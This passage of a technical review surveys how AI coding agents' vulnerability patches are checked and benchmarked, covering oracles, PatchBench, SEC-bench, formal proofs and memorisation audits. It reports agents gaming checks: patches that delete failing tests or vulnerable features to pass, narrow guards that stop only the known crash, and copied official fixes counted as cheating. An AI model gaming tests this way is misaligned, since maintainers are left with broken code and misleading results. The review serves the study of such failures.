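| Kumushi | Codex | GPT-5.2 | 85.4% | 86.0% | $4.02 against $0.86 |
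| MemRepair | OpenHands | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.0% | 38.5% | $0.26 against $0.18 |
| P2Patch | Claude Code, single pass | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.7% | 78.1% | $2.09 against $0.45 |

The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues, who used the same 178 bugs as the PatchAgent paper. A patch had to block the PoC, pass the project's tests and withstand every crashing variant a fuzzer found in 12 hours. The MemRepair row covers the 200 SEC-bench bugs, without fuzzing. The P2Patch row gives the average share of hidden attacks stopped.

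Restrictions in a harness that helped an older model may well limit a newer one. If the fuzzing test is left out, PatchAgent with GPT-5.2 repaired 154 of the 178 bugs, only three more than it had with Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, though the two papers may have allowed different numbers of attempts. Codex with GPT-5.2 repaired 174. PatchAgent limits the model to viewing code, finding definitions and testing patches, while Codex can write and run its own tools, as it did in mruby.

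Results also vary widely among specialised systems. Wang and colleagues tested another one, LoopRepair, which repaired four of the 178 bugs because the program analysis it depends on produced usable output for only five.

Kumushi and Codex score almost the same in the table, but human reviewers preferred Kumushi's patches more often. Eight graduate students with experience in security research compared the patches, three students per bug, without knowing which system had written which patch. On the 144 bugs where both systems' patches passed the automatic tests, they preferred Kumushi's patch 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and called 37 ties. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0065). They also judged 85% of Kumushi's passing patches to be root-cause fixes, against 78% of Codex's, though that difference could be due to chance. But 28% of Kumushi's patches contained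 unrelated changes, against 22% of Codex's.

But Kumushi's agent received written guidelines on what makes a good fix, and Codex did not. The difference the reviewers saw may have come from those guidelines, which would cost almost nothing to give to Codex, rather than from the 12 hours of fuzzing. Kumushi also spent nearly five times as much as Codex on the model, not counting the fuzzing. With the same budget, Codex might have closed the gap by making several attempts and choosing the best.

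MemRepair offers the best evidence for specialisation. Liu and colleagues compared it with OpenHands, an open-source general agent, and gave both the same tool for checking patches. The version of MemRepair that used only failure pairs repaired 50.5% of the bugs at a cost of $0.19 per bug, while OpenHands repaired 38.5% at $0.18 per bug. Without any memory, MemRepair did slightly worse than OpenHands, so its advantage comes from the stored experience. A project with only a few bugs to repair would have little experience of its own to store.

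General agents also tend to look weak when researchers set them up poorly. Sun and colleagues copied scores from earlier work in which OpenHands, using DeepSeek-V3.2, repaired 20.0% of its SEC-bench sample. Liu and colleagues got about twice that rate with the same agent and model. The samples differed, but the checking tool probably accounts for part of the gap.

P2Patch is partly a purpose-built repair agent and partly a general one, because both of its agents run on Claude Code. Its gain comes from making a general agent follow a stricter procedure. Kumushi's ranked list, DebugHarness's debugger and MemRepair's memories could similarly be added to a general agent. The evidence supports some of these additions, but it does not show that a purpose-built repair agent is better than a general one. None of the papers tests its additions on a model as capable as Mythos Preview, so their value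 for the strongest current models is unknown.

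## How a proposed repair is checked

Most repair agents keep rewriting a patch until it compiles, blocks the PoC and passes the project's tests, so a mistake these checks can't detect has many chances to get through. Researchers use the term "oracle" for any check that decides whether a patch counts as correct. The table lists the common oracles, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Oracle | Wrong patches it catches | Wrong patches it lets through | What it needs |
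|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Code that doesn't compile | All others | A working build |
| PoC replay | Those that leave the reported crash | Guards against one input, deleted features | An input that triggers the bug |
| Regression tests | Those that break a tested feature | Damage to untested features | Tests that cover the changed code |
| Fuzzed crash variants | Guards that are too narrow | Wrong answers without a crash | A PoC and a way to fuzz the program |
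| Developer's test | Those that break behaviour the developers thought to test | Errors elsewhere | The developers' own fix |
| Output comparison | Those that change results on valid inputs | Errors on inputs nobody ran | A correct fix to compare with |
| Second model | Potentially any kind | Potentially any kind | A model with a known error rate |
| Human review | Potentially any kind | Gaps the reviewer doesn't think of | Time and knowledge of the code |
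| Formal proof | Any that violate the proved property | Errors outside that property | An exact statement of what to prove |

The order is approximate because a correct patch has to remove the bug and keep the program working on valid inputs, and some oracles test one of these well but are nearly useless for the other.

### Checks that look for a crash

A successful build shows only that the patched code compiles and links. Replaying the PoC tests the repair itself. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 past bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects and wrote a replay script for each. A correctly patched program may reject the bad input and exit with an error code, so the scripts fail a patch only if the program crashes from the original vulnerability. They run each PoC ten times because some bugs, such as races, don't cause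 a crash on every run.

A patch can pass PoC replay by deleting the vulnerable feature instead of repairing it. Shen and colleagues describe an overflow in nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic. Buttercup, a repair system from the security firm Trail of Bits, stopped the PoC from causing a crash by deleting the whole block of code that extracts metadata from encrypted connections.

Regression tests would catch that deletion if one of them checked the metadata. But passing the tests can be very weak evidence that a repair is correct. PatchBench, Shen and colleagues' benchmark, required each project to have a test suite that compiled and at least one test that passed after the correct fix.

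Fuzzing from the PoC exposes fixes that are too narrow. In rdkit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged a vector just before the write that overflowed it. The PoC no longer crashed the program, but other inputs carried the same malformed values into different arrays and overflowed those. To find such inputs, Shen and colleagues start a fuzzer from the PoC and have it generate inputs that follow the same path through the program for a while before branching off. In ten minutes this produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per bug, compared with four from ordinary fuzzing in the same time.

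An input counted only if it crashed the vulnerable program but not the correctly fixed one. With a new bug, nobody has a correct fix yet, so if a fuzzed input still crashes the patched program, someone has to work out whether the patch is incomplete or the input has hit a second bug.

Crash testing won't expose a patch that replaces the crash with a wrong answer. Such a patch turns a memory-safety bug into a logic bug, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. Logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

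### PHP: a patch that rejects valid calls

PHP's `range()` function returns a list of the values between two endpoints, which may be numbers or characters. Internally, PHP gives every type a number. To decide whether both endpoints were strings, the faulty code added their two type numbers and compared the sum with twice the number for a string. Simplified, it did this:

```c
if (start_type + end_type < 2 * IS_STRING)
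    goto handle_numeric_inputs;
/* from here on, both endpoints count as strings */
```

The two endpoints' type numbers can add up to the threshold even when neither endpoint is a string, if one number is below a string's and the other is above it. In Le and colleagues' account of this bug, GH-13094, the PoC is the call `range(9.9, [])`, which passes a decimal number and an empty array. The code treated both as strings and crashed when it tried to read the contents of one of them.

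PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check for pairs of endpoints that are not both strings. A more defensive patch keeps the sum but throws an error just before the string access if either endpoint is not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests.

But PHP permits mixed calls such as `range(9.9, '0')`. It converts the string to a number and returns a numeric list. The defensive patch makes this call fail with a `ValueError`. The developer's test, which the project's developers added with their fix, reveals the damage. It makes the mixed call and compares the result with the exact list PHP should return. More fuzzing wouldn't reveal the damage, because throwing an error is not a crash.

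Developers write such tests partly because the existing ones don't cover the code they are changing. A new bug has no developer's test because it hasn't been fixed yet. Fixed bugs often lack one too, and Le and colleagues left out any bug whose fix came without a test. An agent can write its own test, but if it wrongly believes that `range()` should reject mixed endpoints, its test will probably contain the same mistake.

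Developers' tests can also reject a good patch. Some check a project's conventions and intended design as well as the repair, so a patch that removes the bug but produces a differently worded error message could fail.

### mruby: a guard far from the error

CVE-2022-1276 is the mruby bug in which the compiler failed to pack a call's arguments into an array, and the virtual machine, given a count of 15, read them as if it had. The developers corrected the compiler, while the agent only made the virtual machine confirm that the first value is an array. Three inputs show the difference:

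| Input with 13 ordinary arguments | Agent's guard | Developers' fix |
|---|---|---|
| The PoC, which assigns to part of a string | No crash | No crash |
| A similar assignment to part of an array | Out-of-bounds read | No crash |
| The string assignment, with an array as first argument | No crash, but the wrong arguments | The right arguments |

PoC replay covers only the first row. Fuzzing could expose the second, if the fuzzer happens to change the string into an array and keeps the program valid. The third input doesn't crash either version, so catching the error requires checking what the program computes.

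Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to check proposed repairs. For each bug, they prepared a reference fix, checked it by hand, and collected fuzzed inputs that crash neither the vulnerable program nor the fixed one. They run the reference version three times on each input and discard any input whose output varies. They then run the agent's version on the remaining inputs and compare its final outputs with those of the reference version. They compare only final outputs because two correct programs can pass through different intermediate states, so a check on those states may reject a good patch.

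The comparison catches errors that the other automatic checks miss. In assimp, a library for importing 3D models, a loop skipped a face of the model without advancing a counter, which led to an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces the program returned.

Codex wrote 18 patches that passed every check except this comparison. Shen and colleagues read all 18 and found no unfair rejections. But when they read the patches that had passed every check, they found that 7.1% of those from Codex and 6.8% of those from Atlantis, a specialised system, left the root cause partly unfixed. These patches changed more of the program than necessary, in ways that none of the test inputs exercised.

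A new bug has no reference fix, so Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one. They note that this comparison can't allow for results that a correct patch is meant to change. On the third mruby input, the vulnerable program already computes its answer from the wrong arguments. The comparison would therefore wrongly pass the agent's patch, which preserves that answer, and wrongly fail the developers' fix, which changes it.

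### Models as judges

A second model can judge a patch without a reference fix or a test. Lbath and colleagues treat this as a separate task, in which the judge should accept correct fixes and reject wrong ones, even if they pass the tests.

Few error rates have been published for language models that judge patches. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of vulnerability repairs in Go, Python and JavaScript, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 judged patches that the researchers had also tested by running them, and the verdicts matched the test results about 80% of the time. Some of the mismatches were valid fixes that the judge rejected because they looked different from the developers' own. In vuln-fix-bench, from the security company Mobb, a model agreed with careful human review on 85% of CVE fixes. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first measures agreement with tests, which are sometimes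 wrong, and the second measures agreement with people.

An agreement rate also doesn't show how many wrong patches get through. If 85 of 100 patches are correct, a judge that approves everything will agree with the human reviewers 85% of the time. What matters is how often the judge accepts a wrong patch, how often it rejects a correct one, and how good the patches are to begin with. Suppose it makes either mistake 15% of the time. The result then depends heavily on the agent it is judging:

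| Correct patches, of 100 | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of accepted patches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 51 | 6 | 11% |
| 20 | 17 | 12 | 41% |

In both cases, using the judge is better than accepting every patch. But with the weaker agent, about two in five of the patches a maintainer merged on the judge's approval would still be wrong. A judge's approval is therefore least reliable for the bugs that agents are worst at fixing.

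More recent systems give the judge evidence. *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can start from only a written description of a vulnerability. Three agents work separately. The first traces how an attacker's input could reach the faulty code, the second builds an input that reproduces the problem, and the third lists which inputs the program must block and which it must still accept. A reviewer agent then checks the findings against each other, partly by rerunning the reproduction. The reviewer is not allowed to count agreement between agents as evidence or to confirm a claim that rests only on the original description.

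Another agent turns the findings into a list of test cases with expected results. Claims that nobody could confirm stay on the list, marked as unverified. A patching agent writes the fix and runs every case. The patch reviewer then sees the findings, the test results and the code change, but not the patching agent's reasoning. It can reject a patch that passes every case, which matters because the system wrote the cases itself.

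This procedure builds the missing oracles for a new bug. Most repair agents lack the list of inputs that must keep working. A good list would have included PHP's mixed call, but it is unclear whether an agent would include it.

Shi and colleagues tested the system with three models. It resolved an average of 79.1% of the PatchEval tasks, compared with 71.9% for OpenCode, the better of two general agents given the same models and the same five hours per task. On SEC-bench it resolved 93.1%, against 83.3%. According to Shen and colleagues, SEC-bench only replays the original PoC, so its result there is weak evidence that the reviewer catches patches that damage valid behaviour. Both scores also measure the whole system rather than the reviewer alone. On PatchEval, about a fifth of the tasks ended with no patch or with one that failed the hidden tests, even though the reviewer could send faulty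 patches back until time ran out. Because the system uses the same model for every role, the reviewer may well miss the same faults as the patching agent.

### People reading the change

Replaying a proof-of-concept exploit gives the same result for a fragile patch and a solid one, as noze's *Model-generated patches* points out in an account of a study by the password-manager company 1Password. A solid patch acts on the cause of the bug rather than on the input, and at present a person checks this by reading the change. If a fix filters out dangerous characters, for example, the reviewer should ask whether an attacker could get past it by encoding them another way.

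Reading a patch is an effective check only if the reviewer knows what to ask. For the defensive PHP patch, the reviewer would have to know that `range()` accepts a number together with a string. To see the problem with the mruby guard, which looks like a sensible precaution, the reviewer would have to ask how a count of 15 could arrive without an array and trace the answer back into the compiler. A maintainer who has worked on the project for years may know such things, but one who inherited the code may not, and an outside reviewer almost certainly won't.

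Incomplete fixes get past human reviewers too. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists three from well-known Python projects. An incomplete fix in PyYAML, which reads configuration files, later allowed attackers to run code. One in the image library Pillow left an overflow in its TIFF decoder, and one in the web framework Django still allowed an input that could make text matching extremely slow. Careful readers also disagree, as the two raters in the study by Sijwali and colleagues did about which changes were at the actual defect.

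### Formal proof, and what "bounded" leaves out

A formal proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In bounded model checking, a tool translates the program and a property, such as "no access outside a buffer", into a logical formula. A solver then looks for any execution that violates the property. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) explains that engineers limit loop iterations, recursion depth or data size to make this feasible. If a patched loop still overruns its buffer on the 21st pass, a check limited to 20 passes will miss the error.

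Model checking requires someone to specify the property to be checked and the conditions under which the code runs. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), agents write this specification and an existing model checker does the checking. It either proves that the property holds up to a fixed number of steps or returns a concrete counterexample, which a repair agent could replay as a new proof of concept (PoC).

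In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries never crash, within stated limits. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each entry point is a fuzz harness, a small test program that projects write so that a fuzzer can feed inputs to their library. The system compiles the harness and the library, with sanitizers on, into one program for the RISC-V processor. It then generates a theorem stating that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory-safety violation and no failed assertion. Claude writes the proof, typically about 600,000 lines, and an independent proof checker verifies it, so people have essentially no need to read it.

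If Claude finds a real bug during the proof, it patches the library and has to prove the theorem again for the patched program. For crashes, this second proof is a far stronger check on the repair than fuzzing. But an agent could also satisfy the theorem by removing so much of the program that what remains can't crash. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalise patches, log and audit each one, and give Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. That last proof is potentially the most useful for repair, because a patch that provably changes nothing except on inputs that used to crash can't have damaged valid behaviour.

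"Bounded" here refers to a limit on the size of the input. Unlike in bounded model checking, the proofs cover loops of any length. This 64 MB limit is the least worrying restriction, because the researchers can raise it and run the proof again.

A more serious restriction is that each proof covers only the calls its harness makes. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library that opens a stream, reads from it and closes it. The read function should copy no more bytes than remain in the stream, but a bug lets it copy up to the stream's total size. The harness reads only once, when the whole stream still remains, so the theorem is true and the proof succeeds. But a program that opens a 64-byte stream and makes two 40-byte reads runs 16 bytes past the end, even though it uses the library as intended.

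Real harnesses leave out many of a library's functions. In 29 of the libraries with public proofs, Lim and colleagues found that the harness called an average of 22.1% of the functions the library offers to other programs. The figure was 58% for the compression library zlib, 6.5% for cJSON and 0.7% for the web cache Varnish. These percentages overstate coverage, because a function counts as covered if it appears in the harness, even if the harness tests few of its uses.

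The proofs also assume a single thread, so they provide no evidence about data races or other concurrency bugs. They apply to the RISC-V program that the system compiled. Most people run the same libraries on other processors, in versions built by other compilers, and the proofs don't automatically carry over to those versions.

A proof that a program cannot crash also doesn't rule out wrong answers. An attempt to prove that no Ruby program can make mruby read outside its memory would fail on the agent's patch, because the array assignment can still cause such a read. If the agent then added the same guard to every routine that reads arguments, the proof could succeed even though the compiler still passed arguments in the wrong form. Some harnesses also test results, for instance by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing it with the original, and in those cases the proof covers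 that behaviour too.

Every proof relies on parts that nobody has proved. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib verified in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that Lean programs depend on. Anthropic and Theorem largely avoid this gap by proving the whole compiled program, including its support code, but they still have to trust the proof checker and their models of the processor and Linux.

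Proving a program correct requires a specification of what it should do. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of libsignal, the code that implements the Signal messaging protocol. Their 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that readers must take on trust. That effort may make sense for a protocol that protects a very large number of people's messages, but it would be excessive for most single patches unless the project already had a specification to reuse.

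Lim and colleagues propose writing better harnesses, an improvement that takes fewer resources. For the same 29 libraries, agents wrote harnesses that turn each input into a sequence of calls and skip any call that the library's rules forbid. These harnesses call 89.3% of the functions on average, and ordinary fuzzing with them has already found new bugs. Proving them is harder, because the proof has to hold after any number of earlier calls. Lim and colleagues have published the harnesses as an open challenge.

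## Benchmarks built from known bugs

Bugs that developers have already fixed are convenient for testing agents because their proof-of-concept inputs (PoCs) still crash the old versions, and the official fixes show what a correct repair looks like. A benchmark gives every agent the same bugs and scores the patches by the same rule. The scores are too high if the rule accepts bad patches, or if a model's training data included the official fixes and the model reproduces them.

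### The first scores

*AI-powered patching* (Nowakowski and Keller, January 2024) reports an early result from Google, where a language model fixed 15% of the bugs that sanitizers caught during unit tests. The bugs came from Google's own C, C++, Java and Go code, not from a fixed benchmark. A small model trained on thousands of past bugs predicted which file needed changing, and the language model then received the whole file. The first models tried fixed about 5%. A version of Gemini that Google had trained on several thousand earlier sanitizer fixes reached 15%.

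Reviewers rejected 10–20% of the patches that passed the automatic tests because they didn't fix the bug or made the code worse. Some of the model's suggestions deleted the failing test, and one removed a data race by making parallel code run sequentially.

In April 2025, Meta released AutoPatchBench, a public set of 136 C and C++ bugs drawn from ARVO, a collection of more than 5,000 reproducible bugs that OSS-Fuzz had found. Meta tested a simple patch generator on the 113 bugs whose cause lies within a single function. The generator showed a model the functions on the crash's call stack, asked it to rewrite one of them, and retried until the program compiled and the original crashing input no longer crashed it. With each model tested, the generator produced such a patch for about 60% of the bugs. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes and compared its internal state with that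 of the officially fixed version. Only 5–11% of the bugs had a patch that passed these checks.

Even those figures were probably too high. Security experts reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the fuzzing, and accepted five. The state comparison had passed those five and seven others that the experts rejected. If those 44 were all the patches that passed fuzzing, the model correctly repaired about 4% of the 113 bugs. This was partly because the patch generator couldn't look beyond the call stack, and Meta found that the cause of a bug was often outside it.

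### SEC-bench: from 34% to 97%

Several of the repair systems described earlier report scores on SEC-bench, which Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built mostly with agents. For each of 898 public vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, the agents tried to compile the vulnerable version, reproduce the crash and prepare a working fix. They succeeded with 200. Two of the researchers then inspected every case by hand and deleted ready-made patches from the bug reports that the tested agents would see.

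A benchmark built this way favours bugs that are easy to reproduce. SEC-bench includes only two of the 48 candidate bugs from PHP, while four projects (GPAC, ImageMagick, mruby and LibreDWG) supply 115 of its 200 bugs. A repair method that suits those four projects will score well on SEC-bench even if it does poorly on others.

A patch counts as a success if the program compiles and the proof of concept no longer triggers the sanitizer error. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result in 2025, succeeding on 34.0% of tasks. Many failures had little to do with understanding the bug. In a comparison on 80 of the tasks, 62% of OpenHands's failures were patches in an invalid format, and one attempt on a GPAC bug changed about 7,000 lines. Scores also varied a lot by chance. Lee and colleagues ran one set-up five times and got an average of 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points.

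By 2026 the benchmark had grown to 300 tasks. Shen and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on it, with a limit of $5 per task, and the agent passed 97.3% of the tasks. With pass rates this high, the benchmark can hardly distinguish between good agents.

The 97.3% is the share of crashes stopped, whether or not the repair was correct. Codex changed a function on the crash's call stack in 81% of its patches. That is often the right place, but the developers made their fix elsewhere in 92 of the 300 tasks, and 64% of Codex's patches for those tasks still changed a function on the stack. Some of these patches may be sound alternatives to the official fix. Others, like the mruby guard, treat only the symptom, but the benchmark scores both kinds the same way.

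### How PatchBench selects and disguises its bugs

PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, is meant to fix both problems. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, covering 16 types of weakness.

The researchers began with bugs from ARVO and looked for those whose cause is far from the crash. They ran each PoC and recorded the call stack at two moments: when the program first reached the code that the developers later fixed, and when it crashed. They kept a bug only if the fix lay in functions that were not on the crash's call stack. They also required the two stacks to have little in common, which they measured as

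ρ = |*P* ∩ *C*| / |*P* ∪ *C*|

where *P* is the set of functions on the stack at the fix and *C* the set on the stack at the crash. If the stacks contain six and seven functions and share four, there are nine different functions in all and ρ is 4/9, or 0.44. The limit was 0.5, so such a bug would qualify.

Next they moved each bug into a newer version of its project. They reversed the developers' fix to create a change that puts the bug back. Then they used a binary search through the project's history to find the newest version in which that change still applied, the program compiled, the PoC caused the same error, and the original fix removed it.

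The original fix would still work at this point, so an agent could solve the task by reproducing it from memory. To prevent that, the researchers rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it does. They renamed variables, restructured loops, swapped blocks of code and sometimes moved a condition into its own function. They manually repaired any rewrite that broke the program.

The researchers also wrote or corrected every reference fix by hand, because the official ones can be wrong. ARVO lists one commit as the repair of a buffer overflow in Skia, a graphics library. The commit only deleted a macro, which changed the format in which the fuzzer's input was read. The old PoC no longer caused a crash, but the cause of the overflow remained. The researchers discarded bugs like this one. More often, the official fix was sound but came with unrelated changes, which they removed.

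An agent solves a task only if its patch passes both the security checks and the behaviour checks. The security checks replay the PoC and run the fuzzed crash variants. The behaviour checks run harmless inputs under a sanitizer, compare outputs as described earlier, and run the project's unit tests.

### How the 11 agents did

Each agent received the source code, the PoC, the sanitizer report and the commands for building and running the program. It had no web access and could spend up to $5 per task. Its instructions were to target the root cause. The table shows results for nine of the 11 agents as percentages of the 213 tasks.

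| Agent | Model | PoC stopped | Security checks passed | Behaviour checks passed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 62.0 | 47.9 |
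| OpenHands | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| Buttercup | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3 | 58.2 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| RoboDuck | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |

On average, the 11 agents stopped the PoC 83.1% of the time and solved the task 45.3% of the time, so PoC replay alone inflated the solve rate by a factor of 1.83. The factor ranged from about 1.6 for RoboDuck to 2.3 for OpenHands with GPT-5, so the average can't be used to convert scores from older benchmarks. PoC replay also misranked agents. In the same harness, GPT-5 stopped far more PoCs than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

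In whole numbers, Codex stopped the PoC in 207 tasks and solved 126. Of the 87 it didn't solve, 48 passed the security checks but failed on behaviour, 25 did the reverse, and 14 failed both. So the larger risk with the strongest agent is a patch that stops the crashes and damages the program. (The behaviour figures for the weaker agents look better than they are. A program that nobody has changed would pass many of those checks, which probably explains why RoboDuck scores higher on behaviour than on stopping the PoC.)

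The top three agents are too close to rank, since only five tasks separate the first from the third. Codex's score also slightly overstates how many bugs it fully fixed, because 7.1% of its passing patches left part of the root cause in place. Excluding those patches would lower its score to about 55%.

But PatchBench's bugs are harder than average. It includes only bugs that the developers fixed outside the crash's call stack, which account for 92 of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench. An agent that solves 59% of PatchBench's bugs would presumably do better on an ordinary mix. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) supports this. On 63 bugs that were not chosen for difficulty, the best general agent repaired about 71%, as judged by people who read every patch.

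Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck were the top three systems in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a US government competition in automatic bug finding and repair that ended in 2025. All three did worse than general agents using the same models, even though Atlantis could spend up to $20 per task. Their designs date from a time when models needed more guidance. For example, one part of Atlantis can change only one function per patch, and another rewrites its whole set of patches from a fixed template at each attempt. RoboDuck gives up if a patch can't be applied. In 23.5% of tasks, Buttercup's search component failed to find the relevant code and the system produced no patch.

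Among the general agents, the model usually mattered more than the harness. OpenHands solved from 31.5% to 58.2% of the tasks depending on the model, whereas with GPT-5.6 Sol it came within a percentage point of Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, solving nine percentage points more in Claude Code than in OpenHands.

All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks. At least one agent solved each of the other 146, so even a perfect judge choosing among all 11 agents' patches would solve only 146 of the 213 tasks (68.5%), 20 more than Codex solved alone.

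### Bigger budgets and the remaining failures

Shen and colleagues also gave three of the agents up to $25 per task. Codex's success rate rose from 59.2% to 61.5%, a gain of five tasks, by the time the limit reached $15, and did not improve beyond that. Claude Code's rate rose from 56.8% to 58.2%, and that of OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash from 44.1% to 46.4%. The agents reached the $25 limit on at most 1.4% of the tasks, so most failed runs ended for other reasons.

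A likely explanation is that the agents could compile a patch and replay the PoC against it, but could not see the stricter checks. Once a patch passed PoC replay, the agent got no error message to show that it needed more work. More money might help if it were spent on higher reasoning effort or several independent attempts, since all the models ran at medium effort and the extra budget paid only for longer runs.

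The most common failure was adding a local guard close to the crash: a bounds check, a null check, a larger buffer or an early return. This accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed a later check. The proportions were similar for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 (47 of 87) and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash (39 of 72). All these agents had instructions to find the root cause, so such instructions evidently don't ensure a root-cause fix.

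Other patches stopped all the known crashes but were in the wrong place, so the program still computed wrong results or began to compute new ones. Without the output comparison, the average solve rate would have been 8.1 points higher. Of the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison, 15 were in the wrong place and three contained a check so broad that it rejected valid inputs. Broad checks were rare overall, and agents much more often wrote checks that were too narrow.

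Some agents simply deleted the code that crashed, as Buttercup did in nDPI. This can be the right fix, for example when a program frees the same memory twice and the agent removes the second call.

### Are the agents remembering the official fixes?

Shen and colleagues compared agents' patches on SEC-bench with the developers' patches to estimate how often agents repeat fixes from their models' training data.

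Plain text comparison works poorly for this. On a bug in OpenEXR, an image library, Codex added the same bounds check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. But it worded the error message differently, added a comment and also changed the limit of a loop. The researchers therefore devised a similarity score called DiffBLEU:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU(*D*, *A*) + 0.3 × BLEUw(*D*, *A*) + 0.2 × Syntax(*D′*, *A′*) + 0.2 × Dataflow(*D′*, *A′*)

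*D* and *A* are the lines changed by the developers and by the agent, and *D′* and *A′* are the relevant parts of the code around those changes. All four terms run from 0 to 1:

- BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation, is based on how many short runs of symbols in the agent's patch also occur in the developers' patch.
- BLEUw does the same but gives more weight to programming keywords such as `if` and `while`.
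- Syntax is the share of the agent's code structure that matches the developers' version.
- Dataflow is the share of matching links between the places where a value is set and the places where it is used.

Before comparing patches, the software drops comments and replaces specific numbers and text with placeholders. It also marks each symbol as added or removed, because otherwise a patch that adds a line would resemble one that deletes it.

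Patches that score above 0.75 count as memorised. For example, an agent's patch that scored 0.9 on both BLEU terms and 0.6 on both syntax and dataflow would total 0.78 and count as memorised. With only 0.4 on syntax and dataflow, it would total 0.70 and not count. The BLEU terms contribute at most 0.6, so even identical edits don't count unless the surrounding code also matches to some extent.

The researchers applied the score in two settings. In one, a model on its own was given the faulty code, so it didn't have to find it, and wrote a patch without running anything. In the other, an agent had the whole project and could test its work.

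| Model | Agent | Matches, model alone | Matches, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% |

On average, 11% of patches written by models alone and 25% of those written by agents closely matched the official fix. Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent gathers more of the surrounding code, which helps the model recall the fix.

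A simpler explanation for these matches is that many memory-safety bugs, such as missing bounds checks, have one natural repair that competent programmers will write independently. Agents can test their patches, so they probably get more of them right than a model working alone, and correct patches tend to resemble the official fix. An agent may also have copied the fix from the web or the project's version history, which would produce a match without memorisation.

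To validate the threshold, three of the researchers judged how similar 200 patches by another model, Kimi K2.6, were to the developers' patches. The team set the threshold on half of the patches and tested it on the rest. It produced no false alarms in the test, and the judges considered only 1.1% of the unflagged patches similar. This is good evidence that DiffBLEU detects similar patches, but it doesn't settle where the similarity came from. The judges weren't asked that and could hardly have known. Shen and colleagues say they can't trace particular patches to training data, which the model companies don't publish.

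On PatchBench, where the official fix no longer fits the code, the share of matches fell to between 0% and 1.4%. Part of that drop must come from the choice of bugs. About 40% of the patches scored zero because the agent had edited a different part of the program, which is to be expected when the cause is far from the crash.

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 97.2% of the PoCs on PatchBench, where the bugs are disguised and harder, against 97.3% on SEC-bench. It therefore can't have needed remembered fixes to stop the crashes. The high SEC-bench score mostly reflects how easy PoC replay is to pass. These results don't show whether memory increases the number of fully correct patches. The obvious test would be to run the same agents on the original versions of the 213 bugs, with the same strict checks.

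In 2025, Lee and colleagues looked for memorisation by comparing repair rates on bugs from before and after a model's training cut-off. GPT-4o repaired 33.3% of the older bugs and 40.0% of the newer ones, while Claude 3 Haiku repaired 20.0% of the older bugs and 13.3% of the newer ones. They found no significant difference, but each group had only 15 bugs, so a single repair changes a score by 6.7 points and only very strong memorisation would be detectable.

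The clearest signs of memorised fixes come from SusVibes, a benchmark that isn't about memory safety but tests whether agents' code both works and is secure. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes an audit of agents' work on it by the security company Endor Labs. Some patches reproduced, word for word, comments from the official fix that were hundreds of characters long. Others contained CVE numbers that appeared in the official fix but nowhere in the task. Agents could not have produced either by reasoning about the code. The audit confirmed 182 cases of cheating across all the agents tested and attributed 137 of them to training.

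After Endor Labs excluded such cases and corrected some scoring errors, the security score of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. Part of the drop comes from the scoring corrections, so memorisation accounts for less than nine points. A search for copied comments and CVE numbers would be easy to add to the similarity scores on SEC-bench and would give much stronger evidence of memorisation.

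### Scores for newer models

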